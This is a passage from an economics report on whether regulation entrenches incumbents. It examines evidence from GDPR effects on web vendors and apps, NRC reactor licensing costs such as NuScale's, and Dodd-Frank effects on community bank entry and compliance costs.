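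Websites were more likely to keep the big vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage share of all the links between websites and vendors, then adding up the squares. The index would be 10,000 if one vendor had the whole market. It rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, equivalent to a drop from about 68 equal-sized vendors to 58. Among advertising vendors it rose by 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly.

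Vendor concentration may have risen mainly because of how websites chose vendors, rather than because of a fixed compliance cost. Under the GDPR, a website takes a legal risk when it shares visitors' data with a vendor, and it may prefer a well-known vendor that seems more likely to comply or offers a better service. Small vendors can then lose customers even if complying costs them no more than it costs Google. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without consent notices, which suggests that the websites' choices caused the increase, rather than users refusing to be tracked.

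Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, write that the law also puts companies that deal with consumers directly in a better position than advertising firms that depend on other companies' websites. Google and Facebook have direct relationships with billions of people, while most of their smaller competitors in advertising do not.

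The increase in concentration was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6% more concentrated. Websites may have become less cautious when they saw that regulators were not enforcing the law. The first fines for websites' tracking practices came only at the end of 2020.

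Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law also affected how foreign websites treated European visitors, and sometimes how websites treated everyone else. They relied most on the first week, when other causes had little time to take effect. Three-quarters of the drop in vendors happened within days of the deadline, which makes the law a convincing explanation. The later recovery is harder to interpret, since websites had been adding vendors for years.

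Mobile apps did not show the same pattern. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig and colleagues found no large change in the distribution of tracking software in apps on the British version of Google's app store. Google and Facebook dominated this tracking both before and after the law.

### Did the law empty the app store?

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the following months, the number of available apps fell about a third below its peak. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use.

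Janßen and colleagues were more worried about apps that never appeared. The rate at which developers launched new apps fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40%, which suggests that developers couldn't reliably predict which apps would succeed and abandon mainly the weak ones. The researchers used a model of how readily users switch between apps to estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third, leaving aside any value they placed on privacy.

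Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although its developers also had to comply with the law. Europe accounted for less than 18% of revenue in Google's store, so a European law seemed unlikely to eliminate a third of all its apps.

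Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought the relevant changes came too early or too late. They noted that apps requesting sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter, and that the apps that left had received few updates. Google's removals would also produce both patterns. Apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, left at about the same rate as European ones, which is also consistent with a store-wide change by Google.

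Of 650 German developers surveyed in 2019, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law therefore probably drove out some apps, but the study cannot show that it drove out a third of them.

The decline in entry is harder to attribute to Google's removals, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But it began to fall before May 2018, perhaps because developers anticipated the law or because something else made apps less attractive to build. Users per new app rose by about 63%, as one would expect if developers needed more users to cover a higher fixed cost. Janßen and colleagues did not report whether large developers gained market share, so their study is evidence about the number of products rather than concentration.

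Other research suggests that the law's costs were small on average but uneven across firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites estimates that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% and that production costs rose by between 0.1% and 0.6%. According to the paper, the finding that small firms bore a heavier burden is more reliable than any of these figures.

### Easing a rule and imposing one

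Rogers found that lighter rules increased entry, but stricter rules could reduce it by more or less than that amount. When the FDA eased its rules, established companies had already paid for approval, so they had little reason to leave. A new rule may drive out existing firms as well as deter new ones, unless it exempts products already on sale.

Existing firms and potential entrants also respond at different times. Janßen and colleagues point out that the owner of an existing app knows what it earns and can keep it running until the law takes effect. A developer considering a new app has to guess its future revenue and may give up as soon as the law is announced. A comparison that starts on the day a rule takes effect can therefore miss part of the decline in entry.

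Easing a rule can release a backlog. After the FDA moved devices from strict to moderate rules, submissions of new devices jumped almost immediately, while patents rose only gradually. Some companies probably had finished products waiting, including ones they already sold in Europe. Entry in the first years after a rule is eased may therefore be higher than in the long run. Early effects can also be misleading when a rule is imposed. The websites dropped vendors in May 2018 but had taken on new ones by December.

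Europe has since tightened its own rules for medical devices, which could provide the reverse of Rogers's experiment. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026), the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested until recently on companies' own reports. In an economic model published in 2026, delays could reduce innovation because a company's patent keeps running while it waits for approval, so a longer review leaves less time to sell the device without competition. The model estimates how much less companies would invest in new devices, but it cannot show how many companies actually gave up on them.

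## Cost records and case histories from reactor licensing

NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing one application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Most of the market for the companies already building reactors disappeared, though they should have done very well if costly approval protects established firms.

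### How a reactor gets its licences

Under the original process, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the main steps:

1. The company submits a safety analysis of the design and the site, including how the plant would respond to various accidents, and an assessment of its environmental effects.
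2. NRC staff review the application and publish a safety evaluation and an environmental impact statement. An independent committee of reactor-safety experts gives its own advice.
3. A three-member board holds a public hearing, which the law requires before the NRC can issue a construction permit. Opponents can ask to take part as full parties.
4. The company builds the plant and submits a final safety analysis. The staff and the committee review this too, and people whose interests the operating licence might affect can request another hearing.

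By the fourth step, the company has spent most of the construction cost. If the NRC then requires changes, the company pays for them and for the interest on a plant that is not yet earning anything. In 1989 the NRC added an alternative, Part 52, under which a single combined licence authorizes both construction and operation. The licence lists the tests the finished plant must pass. Before the plant operates, opponents can get a hearing only by showing that it has failed or will fail one of these tests.

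Part 52 also lets companies settle some questions in advance. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years without specifying a reactor. A design certification approves a reactor design, independent of any site, for 15 years, and later applications can rely on it without reopening the safety questions it settled. Certification is a fixed cost for each design, as clinical trials are for each drug.

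The NRC also bills applicants for every hour its staff spend on an application, apart from some introductory meetings, because Congress requires it to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) lists six design certifications that each took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours. The average was 179,395 hours, or about $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour.

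Operating reactors also pay an annual fee, which the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets at $5.88 million for each of the country's 95 power reactors, including a charge for spent fuel and decommissioning. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time would pay about 75 cents per megawatt-hour, and a 50-megawatt reactor would pay about $15. The NRC therefore introduced a variable fee for small reactors in 2016. It had not charged anyone this fee by June 2026, because no small modular reactor was operating commercially in the United States.

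### NuScale's design certification

NuScale's first design was a 50-megawatt module that cools its core by the natural circulation of water, without pumps. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* shows that the agency received the application in January 2017, accepted it in March, and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020, 11 days ahead of schedule. The certification then required a rulemaking and did not take effect until February 2023, six years after NuScale applied. It was the seventh reactor design certified in the United States, and Fortune (2023) noted that the other six were for large conventional reactors.

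NuScale's application ran to about 12,000 pages, with more than 2 million pages of supporting material. Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* reports that the review took more than 250,000 staff hours and that the fees were about $70 million. NuScale told the NRC in 2021 that developing the application and getting it reviewed had cost more than $500 million, so the fees were at most about a seventh of the total.

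An NRC official had pointed out this difference before NuScale applied. Bradford (2015), in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, wrote that companies had paid $50 million to $75 million in fees to certify large reactors, and that the often-quoted estimates of $800 million or more were mostly for designing and testing the reactor.

A company would have to do much of this work even without a regulator, because few utilities would buy an untested reactor. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) describes how NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipes or testing a new valve for the emergency cooling system. The valve tests led to many design changes. NuScale and the reviewers also had to resolve whether boron, which absorbs neutrons, could spread so unevenly through the cooling water that the chain reaction would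 restart after a shutdown.

The NRC also made the review more expensive. It gave NuScale no estimate of the cost and exceeded its own internal estimates. Its reviewers didn't always know how much the part they were checking mattered to the reactor's overall safety. NuScale complained that the agency demanded more of each new applicant, whether or not this made reactors safer. Regulation in this case therefore probably cost more than the $70 million in fees and well below $500 million, leaving aside the cost of waiting.

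NuScale also had help that most newcomers lack. The engineering company Fluor backed it, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) attributes the approval to more than $400 million in federal funding for small reactors since 2014.

A less familiar technology could cost more to review. In a comment on Bradford's article, Rod Adams, who had founded a reactor company that later closed, noted that NuScale's design was a refinement of existing water-cooled reactors. The developer of a molten-salt reactor might have to pay $5,600 an hour for 20 regulators to attend classes on its technology. Later applicants would benefit from this training without paying for it, just as later makers of a new kind of medical device benefit from the first company's application for approval.

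NuScale's first project failed even though the NRC had approved the design. A group of public utilities based in Utah planned to build six modules in Idaho. In January 2023, the project's estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The utilities blamed higher interest rates and more expensive steel and other materials. The $4 billion increase in estimated cost was about eight times what NuScale had spent on certification. Too few utilities signed up to buy the power, and NuScale and the group cancelled the project in November 2023.

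The project would have used a 77-megawatt version of the module, which the certification didn't cover. NuScale had to apply again, and the NRC approved the larger version in May 2025. According to Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order*, the second review took less than two years and cost less than expected.

### Why American reactors became expensive

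Licensing can also raise the cost of construction, which is much larger than the cost of certification. Studies often compare reactors by their overnight cost, which is what a reactor would cost if the builder finished it overnight and paid no interest. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and fell in some countries and periods. Lovering et al. concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

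Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected first that interest is a real cost, and a large one for long projects. A company that spends $4 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 8% interest would owe about $0.9 billion in interest if construction takes five years and about $2 billion if it takes ten, but the overnight cost is $4 billion either way. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the harm from delay, whether regulators or builders caused it.

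The critics also questioned the data. The French figures came from an official audit that had excluded €10 billion of engineering and other costs. Including these and all the interest raises the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. The falling costs in the early American data came from small demonstration plants and from reactors that utilities bought under fixed-price contracts in the 1960s. Koomey and colleagues considered these a poor guide to later reactors. In the modern era, costs seemed to fall only in South Korea, where the figures came from the national utility and nobody had audited them independently.

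These are good reasons to doubt that reactors elsewhere escaped rising costs, but they cast less doubt on the finding that costs rose unusually fast in the United States. If the technology is similar everywhere, something about the country must explain the difference, possibly its regulation. But countries also differ in reactor size and in how they organize their utilities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation as well as the British comparison did for drugs.

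Both sides agree that regulation became more expensive after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by a co-author of the 349-reactor study, says that about a third of the American fleet was then under construction and that the cost of these plants rose sharply. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident led to stricter rules and longer delays, but point out that 40% of American cancellations came before it.

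*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines five decades of American costs by component. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as the cost of supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. Containment buildings, meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

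Some soft costs come from regulation rather than bad management. If a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to revise their drawings while crews wait, and supervisors spend some of their time documenting work for inspectors. The study is good evidence that safety rules were not the only major cause, but the division between hardware and soft costs does not show what share regulation caused.

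Later plants built to an existing design also cost more than the first one. Established firms in many industries have lower costs than newcomers because they have learned from experience, but American reactor builders apparently had no such advantage to protect.

### Cancelled orders and bankrupt builders

Four companies supplied nearly all of America's large power reactors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. In the early 2000s, when 103 reactors were operating, the NRC counted about 100 more plants that had begun licensing but never completed it. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand contributed to the cancellations, so licensing was not responsible for all of them.

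The number of reactor builders fell as well. Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors, and Combustion Engineering's nuclear business became part of Westinghouse in 2000. In Hviid and Olczak's model, the remaining firms would have gained, because fewer competitors would have shared the same customers. But the reactor builders also lost customers, because a utility that found reactors too expensive could build a coal or gas plant, which didn't need an NRC licence. Much of the lost business went to the companies that made those plants and supplied their fuel.

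Reactor licensing is therefore mainly a case of a whole industry's costs rising. The model of raising rivals' costs assumes that the firm behind a rule survives to collect the higher profits, and this assumption fails when customers can switch to a substitute that the rule doesn't cover.

Licensing later gave Westinghouse little protection. By March 2022, the NRC had finished reviewing combined licences for 14 new reactors. Companies built only two of these, in Georgia, and abandoned two more in South Carolina after starting construction. Westinghouse designed all four. It had a certified design and very little competition, but the cost overruns drove it into bankruptcy in 2017.

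There is also little sign that the industry wanted expensive licensing. In 2021 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to aim to complete reviews in less than two years and for less than $10 million. An association of established firms would probably not ask for this if it mainly wanted to keep newcomers out, although its members may want to build new designs themselves. Coal and gas companies gained from the decline of nuclear power, but this does not show that they sought the licensing rules.

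### Who owns the reactors

Ownership of existing reactors did become more concentrated. Until the late 1990s, most utilities that owned reactors had only one or two. Each served its own territory, so had little to gain from raising another utility's costs. State regulators set electricity prices high enough to cover a utility's expenses and a return on its investment. If a reactor was out of service, the utility could run a more expensive plant and usually pass the extra cost to its customers.

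Many states then deregulated their electricity markets and encouraged utilities to sell their power plants. Between 1999 and 2007, independent companies bought 48 of the country's 103 reactors. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that the three largest companies ended up with a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

The reactor sales followed changes in state electricity law, while the NRC regulated sold and unsold reactors alike. The cost of dealing with the NRC may have given companies a reason to combine, since one team of specialists can serve several reactors. But companies had faced that cost for decades without combining on this scale.

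Davis and Wolfram compared the reactors' output over time, and compared reactors that changed hands with those that did not. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in output, worth about $2.5 billion a year, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service under their new owners. An independent owner earns money only when its reactor runs. For a plant with two 1,000-megawatt reactors, running 85% of the time instead of 80% would bring in about $52 million more a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, nearly all of it profit.

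Davis and Wolfram conclude that most of the gain did not come from consolidation itself, so the gain is not strong evidence that bigger companies run reactors better. But greater concentration clearly didn't lead the owners to restrict output. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the finding that reactors produced more after they were sold.

### Fee cuts and deadlines since 2024

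The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, lowered the hourly fee for reviewing advanced reactors, starting in October 2025. The NRC's 2026 rates are $154 an hour for these applicants and $337 for others. The table applies both rates to the staff hours that past design certifications took.

| | Staff hours | Fee at $337 an hour | Fee at $154 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 108,000 | $36 million | $17 million |
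| Average | 179,395 | $60 million | $28 million |
| Highest | 257,104 | $87 million | $40 million |

The discount would save an applicant about $33 million on an average certification, which is less than 7% of what NuScale spent. Any company can qualify if its design is a significant improvement on the reactors under construction in January 2019, so the discount helps an established builder with a new design as much as a start-up. Other companies don't pay for the discount, because Congress excluded its cost from the budget the NRC must recover through fees.

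In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running. The NRC had not set these deadlines when it issued its 2026 fee rule in June 2026, but it introduced caps on fees from October. If a review exceeds its cap and the applicant isn't at fault, the NRC must finish the work without charging the applicant for the excess. Some commenters feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap. The NRC replied that caps would encourage staff to identify important safety problems early.

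The agency has fewer people to meet these targets. It budgeted for about 1,580 full-time staff working directly on regulation in 2026, down from about 1,700 a year earlier, mainly because of resignations. The smaller staff is the main reason the hourly rates went up.

The NRC has also added a third set of licensing rules, Part 53, for reactors of any technology. The older rules were developed around large water-cooled reactors. The NRC intended Part 53 to give developers more choice in how they identify the accidents a design must withstand. By June 2026, the agency had too little experience with Part 53 to set separate fee caps for it, so nobody yet knows how much money it will save.

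More companies with new designs are seeking and getting approval. The NRC has approved NuScale's larger module, and in March 2026 it approved a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is building in Wyoming. The NRC also increased its 2026 budget, partly to handle more work on advanced reactors. But a permit is only an early step in entering the market, as NuScale's cancelled project showed.

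Both companies applied for these approvals before the reforms, so the reforms cannot explain their decisions to apply. NuScale applied for its second approval in January 2023 and received it within a week of the president's order, four months before the lower fees took effect. TerraPower applied in March 2024, before Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, and the federal government had promised to pay up to half the cost of its project. The president's order may have shortened TerraPower's review, but NuScale's second review was faster than its first without the new rules, probably because the NRC already knew the design.

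Demand for electricity from nuclear plants has also risen. The Palisades reactor in Michigan, which closed in 2022, regained operating status in 2025, and the owners of two other closed reactors want to restart them. One is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. Discounts on reviews of new designs don't apply to these old reactors, so their owners must have other reasons to expect a profit.

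## Cost surveys and entry models from banking after 2008

The United States has about 3,900 commercial banks, far more than it has reactor builders, and each bank files detailed accounts with the government every quarter. Researchers can therefore compare what regulation costs banks of very different sizes. They have found it much harder to establish whether the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis reduced the number of banks.

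### What the Dodd-Frank Act asked of small banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 and told regulators to write nearly 400 rules. Large banks had to hold more capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) and show that they could survive a severe recession. The largest also had to plan how to wind themselves down if they failed. The Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes rules on mortgages and other financial products for households.

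Much of this did not apply to community banks, which researchers usually define as local lenders with less than $10 billion in assets. Money and Banking's *Dodd-Frank, the CHOICE Act and Small Banks* explains that the strictest supervision covered only banks with more than $50 billion, and that banks below $10 billion were exempt from the bureau's direct supervision, although other agencies check that they follow its rules. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Performance of Community Banks Over Time* (2016) adds that the Act helped small banks attract savings by permanently insuring deposits up to $250,000, and moved more of the cost of that insurance to large banks.

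These exemptions suggest that large banks did not write the law to hold back competitors. But the law could still burden small banks more in proportion to their size, because many of its mortgage and reporting rules applied to them too.

### What banks say they spend

Most of the cost figures come from a yearly survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state officials who license and examine banks. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016) used 469 community banks' answers about their 2014 spending. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their noninterest expenses, which include salaries, rent and software. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

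These averages suggest that compliance is only partly a fixed cost. The larger banks spent about 11 times as much on compliance as the smallest, but their total noninterest expenses were about 33 times as large. More than 60% of compliance spending went on staff, and a bank with more customers and products needs more people to check them. A later study of three years of survey answers found a smaller gap. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance took nearly 10% of noninterest expenses at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the largest.

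*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems 2025) uses banks' estimates of how much of each type of expense went to compliance. The table compares the smallest quarter of banks in the 2024 survey (assets below $188 million) with the largest quarter (assets above $922 million).

| Share of expense due to compliance | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
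| Personnel | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| Data processing | 18.0% | 11.1% |
| Legal | 22.9% | 19.2% (difference not significant) |
| Accounting and auditing | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Consulting | 49.3% | 19.5% |

The gap in personnel costs was wider in 2015, when compliance accounted for 12.4% of payroll at the smaller banks and 5.6% at the larger ones. It has narrowed mostly because the larger banks now report spending more of their payroll on compliance.

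*Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks*, by Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt, simulates how hiring extra compliance staff would affect profits at about 5,400 banks, using their 2012 accounts. It assumes that each employee costs $70,000 a year in rural areas and $90,000 in cities. One extra employee would lower the return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) by 23 basis points, or 0.23 percentage points, at the median bank with less than $50 million in assets. The median return at these banks was 61 basis points. A bank with $35 million in assets and that return would earn about $213,000, so an $80,000 employee would take more than a third of its profit. At banks with $500 million to $1 billion in assets, three extra employees would lower the return by only 4 basis points, from a median of 87.

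Hiring one extra employee each would push 13% of the banks under $50 million from profit to loss, and hiring two would push 33% into loss. These results slightly overstate the damage because they leave out the tax a bank saves when its profit falls. They also depend on the salary, since at $42,000 in rural areas and $54,000 in cities, one employee costs the median small bank 13 basis points instead of 23. Even when Feldman and his co-authors assumed that larger banks would hire disproportionately more people, the smallest banks were among the most likely to become unprofitable, because many already earned so little.

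### How far to trust the surveys

Bankers may overstate their costs in the hope of relief. The CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) says the survey lets bankers share their views with policymakers, and notes that its results have featured in Congressional hearings. Siems, the CSBS's chief economist, used the results to argue for lighter rules in an opinion article, *Community banks need compliance relief from Washington*. Only about one bank in ten answers the question on compliance costs, and the bankers most irritated by regulation may be the most likely to reply.

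Exaggeration would not create a gap between small and large banks if all banks exaggerated equally. But small banks have more reason to exaggerate because they are the usual candidates for relief, and the St. Louis Fed economists warn that this could bias their results. They ruled out another explanation, that large banks spend less because they comply less well, since examiners' confidential ratings of bank management were, if anything, better at the larger banks.

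Compliance is also hard to separate from ordinary work. A loan officer who checks a borrower's income is following a mortgage rule, but a careful lender would check it anyway, so banks may differ on whether to count that time as compliance. A figure such as 49.9% of accounting costs is therefore less precise than it looks.

The surveys also cannot show how much Dodd-Frank added to compliance costs, because they began only in 2014. Banks told the CSBS that 24.9% of their compliance costs came from rules against money laundering and 10.2% from the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law on lending in poorer neighbourhoods, according to American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern*. More than a third of the reported cost therefore comes from policies that long predate Dodd-Frank.

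Banks' financial accounts are a useful check because bankers do not prepare them to make a case about regulation. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, found no obvious rise in small banks' noninterest expenses relative to their assets through 2013. If every tiny bank had hired an extra compliance officer, that ratio should have risen, unless savings elsewhere hid the increase. But in a 2016 study summarized by Siems, Ken Cyree found that banking companies with less than $5 billion in assets hired more people, paid more in salaries and earned lower returns after Dodd-Frank. The weak economy of those years could also have lowered returns, but it is a less obvious explanation for the extra hiring.

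### Why people stopped starting banks

From 1997 to 2007, an average of 159 new banks opened in the United States each year, according to the Richmond Fed's *Who Wants to Start a Bank?*. Entry then almost stopped. The Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which opened in Pennsylvania in late 2013, was the country's first new bank in three years.

Two regulatory changes are obvious possible causes of the collapse in new bank entry. In 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began requiring new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three, and Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010. However, most of the collapse came before regulators had written Dodd-Frank's rules. The Council of Economic Advisers calculates that entry by banks with less than $100 million in assets, the size at which most banks start, fell by 98% from 2006 to 2010.

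Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to work out how much of the decline would have happened without new regulation. Their model treats each of about 3,100 counties in each year from 1976 to 2013 as a separate decision. A bank opens in a county if

β₁*X* + β₂*i* + β₃*r* + β₄*R* + ε > 0,

where *X* stands for local demand (population, income and their growth), *i* for the federal funds rate (the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers), *r* for local borrowers' credit problems, *R* for the banking laws in force, and ε for chance. The data on credit problems begin in 1999, so Adams and Gramlich also fitted a version to the years from 1999 to 2013. *R* includes a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 2010 and stays there. It captures the effect of anything that changed around then and did not change back, whether or not it was regulation.

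The interest rate matters because a new bank has no old loans made at higher rates and keeps much of its money in short-term funds until it finds borrowers. From 1984 to 2013, the correlation between the federal funds rate and banks' net interest margin (interest earned minus interest paid, relative to assets) was 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established ones.

The table shows how many new banks the version with credit data predicts under different conditions. The actual number in 2006 was 145.

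| Economic conditions | Post-2010 shift | Predicted new banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 |
| 2013 | Off | 34 |
| 2006 | On | 9 |

Low interest rates and weak demand alone would have reduced entry from 136 new banks to 34, or by 75%. The version of the model that starts in 1976 gives 76%, and most other versions give between 61% and 86%. The post-2010 shift alone would have reduced entry from 136 to 9, or by 94%. The 75% and 94% add up to more than 100% because many people who might have started a bank had more than one reason not to. If the economy deters 102 of 136 founders and the shift deters 94% of the remaining 34, about two banks open.

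Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation could account for anywhere from none of the decline to 93% of it, because near-zero interest rates and new fears about risk arrived at almost the same time as the rules. Peltzman attributed all of a similar shortfall in new drugs after 1962 to the drug law passed that year.

The FDIC's seven-year requirement did not affect existing banks, but they expanded into far fewer new markets at the same time as people stopped founding banks. This is evidence against the requirement being the main reason people stopped. Rules on capital or mortgages, which affect both existing and new banks, could still have played a part.

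The 75% is also uncertain because it depends on how the model treats low interest rates. The model uses the logarithm of the rate, so a fall from 1.1% to 0.1% has a larger effect than a fall from 5% to 1.1%. The rate had never been below 1.1% before the crisis, so there was little evidence about how founders would respond to rates that low. When Adams and Gramlich assumed that each percentage point has the same effect, the economy explained less of the decline.

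### What happened when interest rates rose

Few new banks opened even after interest rates rose, which suggests that low rates were not the main obstacle to entry. The Federal Reserve raised its rate to 2.5% by 2018, cut it to near zero in 2020, and raised it to between 5.25% and 5.50% by July 2023. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, reports that community banks' operating income rose markedly. Yet only nine new banks opened in 2023, and the average for 2010–24 was below seven a year, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006.

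Adams and Gramlich's model also predicts nine for the economy of 2006 with the post-2010 shift still in place. The match is partly luck, since 2023 differed from 2006 in many ways, and investors may have doubted that high interest rates would last. Still, it suggests that low rates helped stop entry after the crisis but something more lasting has kept entry low. The FDIC's seven-year requirement doesn't explain the continued low entry either, because the agency went back to three years in 2016 and few new banks followed.

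Jones and colleagues think the lasting cause is mainly technology. Online banking lets an established bank serve a distant town without a branch there, which leaves less room for a new local bank. They fitted a model to the number of new banks nationwide each year from 1960 to 2023. They measured technology by private investment in information technology, and regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register (where the government publishes its rules) and the average starting capital of new banks.

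With nearly all its variables at their long-run averages, the model predicts 182 new banks a year. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a variable typically differs from its average, changes this number as follows:

| Variable | Change in new banks per year |
|---|---|
| Investment in information technology | −88 |
| Opening capital | −57 |
| Federal Register pages | −34 |
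| Federal funds rate | +75 |

The model predicts 16 new banks under 2023 conditions. Reducing both measures of regulation by one standard deviation would add 13 a year according to the study's results section, or five or six according to its conclusion. Neither increase would bring entry close to its old level.

The study's separation of the effects of technology and regulation is not very reliable. Most pages of the Federal Register do not concern banks. Investment in information technology and the stock of banking rules have both grown for decades, so a model with only 64 yearly observations may attribute the effect of one to the other. The estimates also depend on the choice of measure. When Jones and colleagues added the share of customers who bank online, investment in information technology no longer had a statistically significant effect. When they measured technology by internet use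 instead, it appeared to encourage new banks, and the estimated harm from regulation grew.

### Whether small banks lost ground faster after 2010

Marshall Lux and Robert Greene argued in a 2015 Harvard paper that community banks had lost market share faster since Dodd-Frank. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, they found that between mid-2010 and mid-2014 these banks' share fell by 22% in commercial and industrial lending, 8% in lending to individuals, and 2% in small business lending.

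The Council, which advised the president who had signed the law, replied that most of the decline came before the law. Community banks' share of all loans fell from about 50% in 1994 to about 20% by 2008, and then held steady. Both sides can be partly right. On the Council's figures, community banks' share of commercial and industrial loans fell from 37% in 1994 to a little over 15% in 2015. If a 22% fall after 2010 brought the share to about 15%, it was about 19% in 2010. Community banks would then have lost roughly one percentage point a year both before and after Dodd-Frank, but the later losses would have been a larger percentage of their remaining share.

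The long decline in the number of banks began when governments removed older rules. For most of the twentieth century, state and federal laws stopped banks from opening branches across state lines, and in many states from having more than one office. These laws protected local banks from outside competitors and kept the number of insured banks at around 14,000 for half a century. Weaker competition kept more firms in business, as in Carlton's example of a cartel that anyone may join. States began to relax the laws in the late 1970s, and Congress lifted most of the remaining limits in 1994. According to Money and Banking, the number of banks with less than $300 million in assets fell from 12,509 in 1988 to 3,335 in 2016, and the pace did not visibly change in 2010. The number with $300 million to $1 billion more than doubled over the same period, partly because small banks grew.

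Feldman and Schreck (2014), in *Assessing Community Bank Consolidation*, tried to separate the effect of regulation from this trend by comparing how fast community banks were disappearing with how fast past patterns predicted they would. Higher regulatory costs had not yet caused faster consolidation than expected, according to Feldman's summary in *The Surprising Truth About Community Bank Consolidation*. This is the right comparison, but they made it early, since regulators took until mid-2016 to finish half of the rules that Dodd-Frank required.

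The Council's later figures also show that banks closed or merged at a roughly steady rate from 2004 on. The American Bankers Association objected in the ABA Banking Journal that 1,708 community banks had disappeared since July 2010. But many would have disappeared anyway, and in earlier decades new banks would have replaced some of them. Regulation may have influenced individual sales. Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest* cites a survey in which 85% of bankers called the cost of regulation important when they considered an offer for their bank. The survey does not show how many would have refused the offer under lighter rules.

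### Relief since 2018

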